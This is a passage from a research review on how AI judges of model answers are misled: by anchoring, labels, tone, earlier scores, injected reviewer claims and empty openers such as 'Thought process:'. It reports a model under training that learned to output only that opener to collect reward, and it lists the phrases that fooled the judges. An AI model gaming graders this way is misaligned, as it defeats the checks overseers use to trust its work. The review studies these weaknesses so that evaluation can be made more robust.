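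The commit-first result for Qwen3-4B comes from a small sample. Fewer than 100 of the 128 responses were wrong, so the 1.2% rate means the judge accepted about one of them. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, still far below 71.9%.

Zhou concludes that the judge's commitment to its own answer matters, rather than whether it can see the response. In Zhou's account, the recompute judge and the commit-first judge are the same model, shown the same response, and differ only in whether the model commits to an answer first.

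### Independence or extra work?

The two procedures also differ in how they reach a verdict. The recompute judge gives a score, which can be too generous whatever the judge has worked out. The commit-first procedure accepts a response only if its answer matches the one the judge committed to. Qwen3-4B's committed answers were right 97% of the time, so it could hardly have accepted many wrong responses under this rule. The 97% is the informative result because it shows that the response rarely led the judge to a wrong answer, even though it was in the prompt.

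The procedures in the table may also differ in how much work the judge could do. The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently, but also to return only a score for the answer, a score for the reasoning and an explanation, and Zhou capped this output at 256 tokens. If the judge filled in the fields in that order, it gave both scores before writing any explanation, much as GPT-4 did with the books. For the other three procedures, Zhou does not state the token budget or whether Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode was on.

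In a replication with responses from Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the judge had 256 tokens to score a visible response, while the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on. In two training runs, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong responses when it scored them directly, and 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems without seeing the responses. Zhou attributes the difference to whether the judge sees the response, but the blind solver also had eight times as many tokens.

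These results fit two explanations. Seeing the response may have changed the answer the judge would otherwise have reached (anchoring), or the judge may never have worked out an answer and instead accepted responses that looked right. Testing two more conditions would help distinguish these explanations. In one, the judge would see the response and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens without having to commit to an answer first. In the other, it would have to commit first and finish within 256 tokens.

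In the earlier example, GPT-4 wrote out a full solution to the inequality and still copied the response's miscount, which is evidence that anchoring happens even when the judge solves the problem itself. Its prompt was a form of commit-first judging, since it required an independent solution before any comparison. So committing first does not guarantee an independent answer while the response is still in the prompt. Qwen3-4B resisted the response's influence on GSM8K, but only blind solving rules out that influence by design.

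### When the judge solves badly

Under the matching rule, a judge accepts a correct response only when it solves the question correctly itself. If it solves a share *s* of the questions, whether or not the response is right, its discrimination is at least

*s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1.

This guarantees 86 points for a judge that solves 93% of the questions and nothing for one that solves half of them.

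Zhou looked for this weakness in programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding tasks. For each problem, a judge picked the program it rated best, and unit tests hidden from the judge determined whether that program worked. The table shows the gap in percentage points (smaller is better) between the share of selected programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests.

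| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commits to a sketch of an algorithm | Commits to a runnable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Committing first narrowed the gap for the 8B judge by 15 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 24). The gap grew for the 1.7B judge, which Zhou attributes to most of that judge's own solutions being wrong. It was also grading programs written by the same model, so it may have repeated the mistakes it was supposed to catch. Zhou writes that committing first helped every larger judge, but the table has no ordinary result for the 4B and 14B judges, so it directly shows an improvement only for the 8B judge.

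The 8B judge still had a gap of 22.7 points, even with up to 24,576 tokens for its own solution and 12,288 for its verdict. Part of the reason may be that two correct programs can look very different, so a judge cannot check for an exact match. After committing to its own solution, it still has to assess the program it is grading, and the ceiling no longer applies. The same is true of essays, advice and most other open-ended writing. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a grading rubric or a set of tests for such tasks, but leaves this to future work.

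### Labels, tone and earlier scores

If anything in the prompt can influence judges, the text around a response should affect their verdicts too. Two experiments tested this by changing only the text around the responses.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had one model write two paraphrased summaries of each document, then labelled the first as a language model's work and the second as an older summarising program's. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs in three ways: giving a direct verdict, considering four listed criteria, or writing notes with supporting quotations, which they could not later change, and scoring the summaries from those notes alone. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B preferred the first summary.

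| Procedure | No labels | Labels shown | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Listed criteria | 97 | 680 | 683 |
| Locked notes | 34 | 39 | 39 |

Depending on which of the five judges was used, the labels moved 29% to 49% of verdicts towards the first summary with the direct prompt and 55% to 71% with the criteria, but at most 1% with locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that asking for structured reasoning made the judges more susceptible. But a judge using the direct prompt never declared a tie and already preferred the first summary about half the time, so only the other half of its verdicts could move. With the criteria, Gemma-2-9B had called 840 of the 1,000 pairs a tie, so far more of its verdicts could move.

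In the last column, the judges still preferred the first summary after the labels were swapped. If they favored summaries labeled as written by a language model, they should have switched to the second. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant labels can change a verdict, but it is poor evidence that judges base their verdicts on the content of the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts, which is closer to a confident wrong answer. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the assertive summary with the direct prompt, 8% to 14% with the criteria and at most 2% with locked notes. These figures have no confidence intervals. The criteria prompt is also a weak test of long reasoning, since its output format is a verdict followed by an explanation of two to four sentences.

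Locked notes, like commit-first judging, require the judge to record something before comparing. In this experiment, they protected judges mostly by leading them to declare ties, in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. Ties were usually right here, as two human annotators also called over 90 of 100 sampled pairs equal. But pairs of equal quality cannot show whether such a cautious judge would still notice a real difference.

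*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier grade influences a judge. Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew this score at random from the range below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

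Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw these details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's average fell by only 0.03 points, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The judges could not have known that the previous score was random, and a real low score would have been some evidence of a weak text. Still, the experiment shows that their verdicts were not independent of earlier ones, which is a problem wherever developers treat repeated judgments as separate checks.

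Anchoring in AI judges works a little differently from the psychological effect it is named after. In the classic experiment, which Kapetanovic and colleagues retell, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. In the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, the exact previous score mattered comparatively little, and most of the change came from adding the block of details at all.

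Their test on industry data is more relevant to wrong answers. Judges sorted items into categories, with human labels as the ground truth, and the prompt could present a wrong category as the earlier verdict. This changed 10% of correct judgments to the suggested wrong category. Where the researchers tried asking for a chain of thought or warning the judge to disregard the details, neither reduced the overall effect on scores.

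### What happens after a judge adopts a wrong step

None of these experiments follows a mistake through a chain of thought, but Jia and Mu (2026) did so in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, using models that were solving problems rather than judging answers. After a model had solved a problem correctly, they altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer.

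| Test set | Solved correctly without interference | Wrong after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model usually ignored the altered step and carried on with the right numbers, rarely remarking on the error. Differences in the kinds of alteration across the three test sets do not explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu altered only numbers, the model still went wrong 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose training emphasised reasoning, followed altered steps less often.

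Zhou's experiment also used GSM8K. If a model that works through such problems nearly always recovers from a false step, as Jia and Mu found, a judge that works through them should recover from most of a response's mistakes too. This supports the explanation that Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong responses largely because it did not do the calculation. The comparison is loose, because Jia and Mu used a different model and altered a single step, while a judge reads a complete derivation that leads to the wrong answer.

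The same results suggest that a judge that adopts a false step from a response is much more likely to follow it to the wrong answer when the problem is harder, even if it would have solved the problem correctly alone. Jia and Mu altered only solutions that were originally correct, so the model had already solved every problem on which it was later misled.

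## Does more thinking make the judge harder to mislead?

Zhou's experiments did not show how much a judge is misled by seeing the response and how much by having too little room to reason. Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by showing judges the same responses and varying only how much the judges wrote before their verdicts. Long reasoning often made small judges slightly worse at grading mathematics. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports a large improvement on similar material. Both experiments used Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. A more likely cause is that Laddha's judges had a reference answer, while those in the other experiment normally did not.

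### Ten tokens or 8,192

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 open models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. The judges graded answers from two models, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the judges. These two models each answered 32,412 questions from eight test sets (three on mathematics, two on science and three on general reasoning), so each judge graded 64,824 responses as correct or incorrect. Thirteen of the judges could work with both budgets.

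In mathematics, eight of the 13 judges were more accurate with 10 tokens than with 8,192, while in general reasoning, eight of the 13 were more accurate with 8,192. The table shows five judges on two of the sets. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, 10 tokens | GSM-Plus, 8,192 tokens | WinoGrande, 10 tokens | WinoGrande, 8,192 tokens |
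|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.01% | 85.50% | 58.52% | 65.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.74% | 91.59% | 71.43% | 94.55% |
| Phi-4 | 96.98% | 90.32% | 93.92% | 92.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.43% | 89.67% | 91.55% | 75.49% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 72.07% | 83.95% | 72.77% | 80.43% |

Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the kind of task. It also seems to depend on the judge's 10-token score. In mathematics, the five judges that gained from reasoning were the five with the lowest 10-token scores. The other eight already averaged above 94% across the three mathematics sets. With reasoning, seven of them lost 0.5 to 2.6 points, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 8.5.

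The judges had little to think about in mathematics because the prompt contained a full worked solution. Both prompts also told them to look only at the final answer and ignore the response's reasoning, so they only had to check whether two answers matched. Laddha and colleagues similarly argue that more deliberation adds little when a judge can match a number or symbol.

The gains in general reasoning are harder to interpret. Laddha and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain on WinoGrande to pronouns that must be resolved step by step. But the prompt already contained the correct option, so the judge did not need to resolve the pronoun. WinoGrande numbers its options 1 and 2, and the researchers' scoring program had to convert these to A and B. If the judge saw numbers in the reference and letters in the response, or the reverse, it may have used some of its extra reasoning to match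 the labels.

The "correct" verdicts may also contain errors. With the long budget, six of the best judges scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag, a question set that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Three of them also scored in that range with the short budget. Judges shown the right option should do better, and such close agreement suggests that the program that determined the correct verdicts got some items wrong.

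Laddha and colleagues tested no thinking budget between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so we can't tell from their results whether a short calculation would have been enough. Other researchers have trained judges at three levels of reasoning effort. For the Qwen3 judges, the long budget also switched on a built-in reasoning mode and some randomness in choosing tokens, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the budget itself.

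### Did the judges follow the response's steps?

To explain Qwen2.5-3B's losses in mathematics, Laddha and colleagues write that its errors with the long budget were concentrated on responses with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. They say the judge followed the response's steps, found them plausible and reached the wrong verdict. They call this "reasoning sycophancy", after the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

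This is Step Tracing going wrong, and it fits what Tu and colleagues found when they showed judges derivations. But Laddha and colleagues don't provide a count of such cases or a transcript of a judge's reasoning to support it, and their accuracy figures fit other explanations equally well. About 30% of the GSM-Plus responses were wrong, so the 10.5-point drop could mean that the judge accepted an additional 35% of the wrong responses, or that it rejected an additional 15% of the right ones, perhaps because it tried to solve the problems itself and made mistakes.

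They do break down the errors of three better judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, but only for the 10-token verdicts. In 60% to 65% of those errors, the judge accepted a wrong response, so this was already the more common error before the judges had written any reasoning. Testing the explanation would require the same breakdown for the long budget and a second long run with the derivations removed. If the judges had been following the derivations, removing them should restore most of the lost accuracy.

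The paper's debate experiment provides better evidence of persuasion. Three copies of Qwen3-4B graded the same response, read each other's reasoning and then reconsidered their verdicts for up to five rounds. When the copies disagreed at first, a copy with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy was 87.04% with debate, compared with 87.81% for a single copy. The overall loss is small, so some wrong copies must have changed to the right verdict too. A copy could also have changed its verdict because it was outvoted, since it saw two opposing verdicts as well as the arguments for them.

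### When the judge has no reference answer

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with their built-in reasoning on and off. Its main test was RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the better response. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, including its accuracy without reasoning when the prompt contained a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

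| Category | No reasoning | No reasoning, with reference | Reasoning, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Harder chat | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

In the last category, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 19 points. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt included a reference, the same model lost 2.6 points on mathematics when it reasoned. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether the judge grades one response or chooses between two. But in the middle column, adding a reference to the prompt gave the judge part of the benefit of reasoning, which supports the idea that the reference matters.

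*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also compares judges with and without reasoning. It finds that reasoning brings large gains on tasks that require structured verification, such as mathematics and coding, and little gain or a loss on simpler evaluations. Laddha and colleagues found the opposite pattern by subject. The results are compatible if reasoning helps when the judge has something to work out, and if a worked solution in the prompt turns a mathematics problem into a simple comparison.

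A case-by-case comparison shows that reasoning corrected many of Qwen3-4B's wrong verdicts and reversed few of its right ones. In mathematics and code, the judge was right only with reasoning on 16.6% of the items and right only without it on 1.7%. In the harder chat category, the figures were 22.5% and 4.0%. So reasoning reversed about 2% of the verdicts that were right without it in mathematics and code, and about 7% in the harder chat category.

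Reasoning helped the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, very little in two categories. Its score rose from 44.5% to 46.6% on harder chat and from 47.8% to 48.1% on safety, still slightly below chance. Longer reasoning may not help a model that cannot follow the problem.

These experiments still don't directly test whether a judge can resist a persuasive wrong answer. In RewardBench, the worse response always appears next to a better one, which gives the judge a competing argument, and often a correct solution, that it would not have when grading a single response. The researchers also did not remove the derivations, so the results show that reasoning judges choose better, but not how much a wrong derivation influences them.

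Laddha and colleagues also tested judging without a reference, using the quality of conversations rather than right and wrong answers. Each judge rated 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers used rank correlation to measure how closely its ratings agreed with those of two much larger models. Rank correlation is 1 when two judges put everything in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason first, scored 0.57, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. When the judges were compared with people's ratings of summaries, however, the ordinary version scored slightly higher, 0.52 to 0.48. Reasoning may have brought the judge's ratings of conversations closer to those of large models, which may differ from people's.

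### Resistance to irrelevant cues

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also tested whether reasoning makes Qwen3-4B's verdicts more stable. The researchers took 1,000 items from RewardBench, changed something that should not affect the choice, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

| What the researchers changed | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
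| The order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A named source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| A demographic label for one source | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant remark about one source | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Extra wordiness in the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

On average, consistency rose from about 85% to 91%. The test in the last row comes closest to a confident wrong answer, because another model rewrote the worse response to make it longer. The rewrite had the largest effect on the judge with or without reasoning, and it still changed about one verdict in six when the judge reasoned.

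A judge that always picks the wrong response is perfectly consistent, so consistent verdicts can still be inaccurate. Reasoning may have made the verdicts more stable simply by making the judge better at the task, since a judge that has solved the problem has a clear reason for its choice and is harder to sway than one that is guessing. This still protects the judge, but the protection should weaken on problems it cannot solve.

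But more thinking can make a judge more sensitive to instructions about how to grade. Laddha and colleagues gave five judges six personas, including a highly critical academic reviewer and a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. They measured sensitivity as the gap between a judge's accuracy under its best and worst personas. With the longer thinking budget, the gap grew from 1.06 to 11.74 points for Phi-4-mini, from 0.55 to 1.36 for Phi-4 and from 0.08 to 0.49 for Qwen3-14B. It shrank from 10.49 to 6.15 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.39 to 0.30 for Qwen3-4B.

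The two largest losses came from opposite errors. As the supportive teacher with 10 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.2 points, and Laddha and colleagues report that it began accepting wrong responses with plausible reasoning. With 8,192 tokens, it was less lenient and lost only 2.4 points in the same role. Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points as the critical reviewer with the long budget because it reasoned its way to nonexistent faults in correct responses and rejected them.

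The persona results are only indirect evidence about how a response persuades a judge, because a persona is an instruction from whoever runs the judge, which the judge has some reason to follow, while a derivation is part of the response it is supposed to check. Researchers have also tried chain-of-thought prompting in a closer case, as a defence against responses that merely open with a phrase that sounds like reasoning.

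### A judge trained to reason, answering without reasoning

Tu and colleagues tested GLM-4-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning. Both gave one-word verdicts, like the other judges in that experiment, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of reasoning about a particular response. On Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, seeing the derivations raised the share of *all* answers that were wrongly accepted from 47.2% to 64.0% for the ordinary version, and from 14.8% to 43.8% for the reasoning-trained one. The table converts these shares to false-positive rates.

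| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, derivation hidden | Wrong answers accepted, derivation shown | Discrimination, hidden | Discrimination, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 35 points | 16 points |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 56 points | 28 points |

The reasoning-trained judge, GLM-4-Z1-32B, accepted fewer wrong answers than GLM-4-32B whether or not it saw the derivations, but seeing them raised its false-positive rate by 38 points, compared with 22 for GLM-4-32B. This larger rise doesn't by itself show that training in reasoning made the judge more responsive to the reasoning of others, because it also had more correct rejections to lose. With the derivations hidden, GLM-4-Z1-32B rejected 81% of the wrong answers, while GLM-4-32B rejected only 39%. Seeing the derivations reduced GLM-4-Z1-32B's share by slightly less than half and GLM-4-32B's by more than half. By this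 proportional measure, neither judge was consistently more susceptible across the answers from other generators and on HotpotQA.

Part of the reasoning-trained judge's advantage comes from rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. On GSM8K, it rejected 57% of Qwen3-8B's right answers when it was not shown the derivations. On HotpotQA without derivations, it discriminated between right and wrong answers less well than the other judge, at 28 points compared with 39. With derivations, the two were almost equal, at 22 and 20 points.

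Training in reasoning therefore did not protect GLM-4-Z1-32B when it had to answer at once. The model might have been harder to persuade if the prompt had let it reason first, as it was trained to do.

### Reaching the right conclusion and overruling it

More thinking can only help if the verdict follows from it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that graded AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Besides thinking, these judges could read the full record of an agent's work, run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and decided that it met, or failed to meet, the requirements.

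The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They graded tasks from five datasets covering software repairs, terminal commands, databases, files and web research. Each judge graded every item three times without the sentence and three times with it, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts. The sentence always contradicted the judge's original verdict. Depending on the judge and dataset, it overturned up to 40% of the originally correct verdicts.

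In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge checked the database and found all 200 rows whether or not the sentence was present. It gave the work a score of 0.99 without the sentence, but when the sentence was there, it deferred to the supposed expert, gave a score of 0.70 and failed the agent.

To find out how often this happened, Brown and colleagues had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. The models had to decide whether the judge had invented evidence, stopped investigating too early, or reached the right conclusion and then deferred. They classified 75% of Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts as deference, and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. The two open models' mistakes were spread more evenly across the three types. These figures also cover subjective aspects of the work, where deference was more common. When the question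 was only whether the task had succeeded, judges were more likely to invent evidence.

Investigating for longer did not reliably protect the judges. When the Claude judges took more steps, the sentence tended to overturn their verdicts more often, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6. When the open models took more steps, it tended to overturn theirs less often, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B. All four correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Difficult tasks might require more steps and leave the judge less sure of its verdict, which would produce a positive correlation even if investigating did no harm.

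Two further results suggest that a response's derivation might influence a judge less than a reviewer's note does. The sentence was about half as effective when the researchers inserted it into the record of the agent's own work, where favorable claims might be expected. It also usually made judges reject good work more often than it made them accept bad work. In software repairs, however, the false claim of success did more damage, possibly because the agent's record already included passing tests that seemed to support it.

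Telling Sonnet 4.6 that a particular fault was present had much more effect than asking it to check for the fault, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A confident wrong derivation also makes direct assertions, which is some reason to expect its tone to influence even a judge that has done its own checking.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet 4.6, which originally changed 18% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones when it read the sentence. Requiring it to list the task's criteria and cite evidence for each reduced this only to 16%. Telling it not to trust earlier reviews and to reach its own conclusion reduced it to 5%. The researchers wrote that instruction knowing which kind of cue they would use, so it would probably work less well against an unexpected one. The instruction also made the judge less likely to correct its mistakes. When its original verdict was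 wrong, the sentence happened to favor the right one, and the judge switched to it in 30% of cases without the instruction but only 12% with it.

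## Phrases that look like reasoning and win acceptance

A wrong derivation gives a judge steps to check, but judges also accept responses with no steps and no answer, only a phrase of the kind that usually opens a worked solution. Other phrases appear alongside real content. A *reflection phrase*, such as "wait, let me check", gives the appearance of careful thought without adding any, and a remark such as "a mathematics expert has validated this" is a claim that someone else has already checked the answer.

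### Empty responses that judges mark as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a model they were training stopped solving questions and wrote little except "Thought process:", which its judge kept accepting. They then tested ten existing judges with ten responses that contained nothing about the question. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were the openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

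The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, past papers of the AIME (a difficult American mathematics competition) and two broader sets, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. The judges had a reference answer for each question, which should have made judging easy. They were also instructed to compare only the final answers and to reply "NO" if the solution was unclear or incomplete. None of the ten responses contains a final answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted "Thought process:".

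| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |

Unlike GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 reasons before it answers. Averaged over all ten responses, o1 had the lower false-positive rate on every test set, and its overall rate was 6.0%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. It still accepted "Thought process:" about one time in nine on NaturalReasoning and MATH, and it accepted that response more often than GPT-4o did on GSM8K. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reasoning protected o1.

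A judge with this weakness can score very well on an ordinary test. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of responses with human-checked verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Developers choosing a judge could not tell from that score that the model also accepts most empty responses.

Phrases that sound like reasoning affect some judges more than others. On Multi-subject RLVR, GPT-4o accepted the three English openers 22% to 29% of the time, but a full stop, comma or colon less than 5% of the time. Llama-3-70B accepted a blank space 76.8% of the time, more often than it accepted "Thought process:", so the wording can hardly explain why it accepted that phrase.

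Zhao and colleagues also searched a collection of 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones similar in meaning to the English openers, then tried six of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50.0% of the time and "Solution:" 36.6% of the time, but "The solution" only 7.6% of the time. The last two differ little in meaning, but "Solution:" looks like a heading that introduces an answer. Because so many variants work, a list of banned phrases would offer little protection.

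### Why a judge would accept an empty response

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Among seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest rate, but its verdicts on real responses hardly agreed with people's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. It averaged 12.6% for the 7B model and 66.8% for the 72B model across all the responses and test sets.

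Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise among the largest judges occurs because they tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Given the jacket question and the response "Solution", such a judge would calculate $72, see that the reference answer is also $72, and report a match. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this occasionally and other models rarely.

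This would be a different failure from anchoring, because the judge finds the right answer but confuses it with the one it is supposed to grade. Wu and colleagues observed judges of logic proofs filling in a missing premise themselves, and a judge that accepts "Solution" is an extreme case of the same habit, because it fills in the entire response.

Removing the question from the prompt should prevent this, because the judge then has nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, removing it lowered the average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must be causing false positives there. One cause may be that the reference answer comes directly after the response in the prompt, so a judge could misread "Solution" as a heading and the reference as the solution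 beneath it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when judging mathematics, but not when judging general reasoning, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They report only false-positive rates for this change. A judge without the question might also reject more correct responses, in which case part of the improvement would come from the judge being stricter with all responses.

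The chain-of-thought experiment further supports their explanation. The researchers had four judges reason step by step about whether the answers matched, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table compares the judges' average false-positive rates in this experiment with their rates when they replied with one word. The averages for the Llama judges on AIME are calculated from the rates for the individual responses.

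| Judge | GSM8K, one word | GSM8K, reasoning and vote | MATH, one word | MATH, reasoning and vote | AIME, one word | AIME, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

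Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of these techniques depends heavily on the model and the subject. In mathematics, however, all four judges accepted the most empty responses on GSM8K, the easiest set, and the fewest on AIME, the hardest, when they reasoned. The Llama judges showed no such order when they replied with one word. These figures fit the explanation that a judge accepts an empty response because its own solution matches the reference, which can happen only on problems it can solve. If so, letting a judge reason would make the failure more common on easy problems, because reasoning allows the judge to solve them.

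The researchers did not test reasoning and voting separately. Voting may account for part of the change, since it turns a judge's slight tendency to accept an item into consistent acceptance. But voting is unlikely to explain a rise from 12.8% to 87.6%, because a judge that usually rejects an item would reject it even more reliably after a vote.

On the broader sets, reasoning and voting lowered the rate for three of the four judges. On Multi-subject RLVR, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.0% to 34.6%.

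So a judge can reason correctly about the problem and still give the wrong verdict if it doesn't check the response against that reasoning. o1's lower rates suggest this is avoidable, because it could presumably solve most GSM8K problems and still rejected most of the empty responses to them. Zhou's matching rule would avoid it completely, because an empty response has no final answer to match.

### Training a judge to reject openers

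Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness with extra training data. They added 20,000 examples of responses that begin a solution but don't finish it to an existing set of 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. To make the new examples, they drew 20,000 questions from the original set, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it "NO". A typical response contains only a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations.

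They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples to predict the verdict, and called them Master Reward Models (Master-RMs). None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. The table shows the false-positive rates for these models and for two comparisons based on the same 7B model.

| Judge | Average over all tests | Highest for any response and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
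| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement came with the original 160,000 examples, although the trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one. The truncated sentences removed most of the remaining errors, especially on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The original examples helped this much even though their verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts most openers. In those examples it was grading real attempts at an answer, and its verdicts on such attempts are usually right.

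The repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, did not reject everything. Its verdicts on 500 real responses agreed with human annotators' verdicts about as well as GPT-4o's did. On the harder version of VerifyBench, Master-RM-7B was 84.4% accurate, compared with 82.5% for the judge trained without the truncated sentences.

The added examples train a judge not to accept an introduction as an answer. They include no complete derivations that lead to a wrong answer, so there is little reason to expect them to help a judge reject such derivations. Zhao and colleagues note that they studied only phrases at the start of a response, and they suggest testing wording that signals reflection, self-checking or backtracking later on.

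### Reflection phrases between two answers

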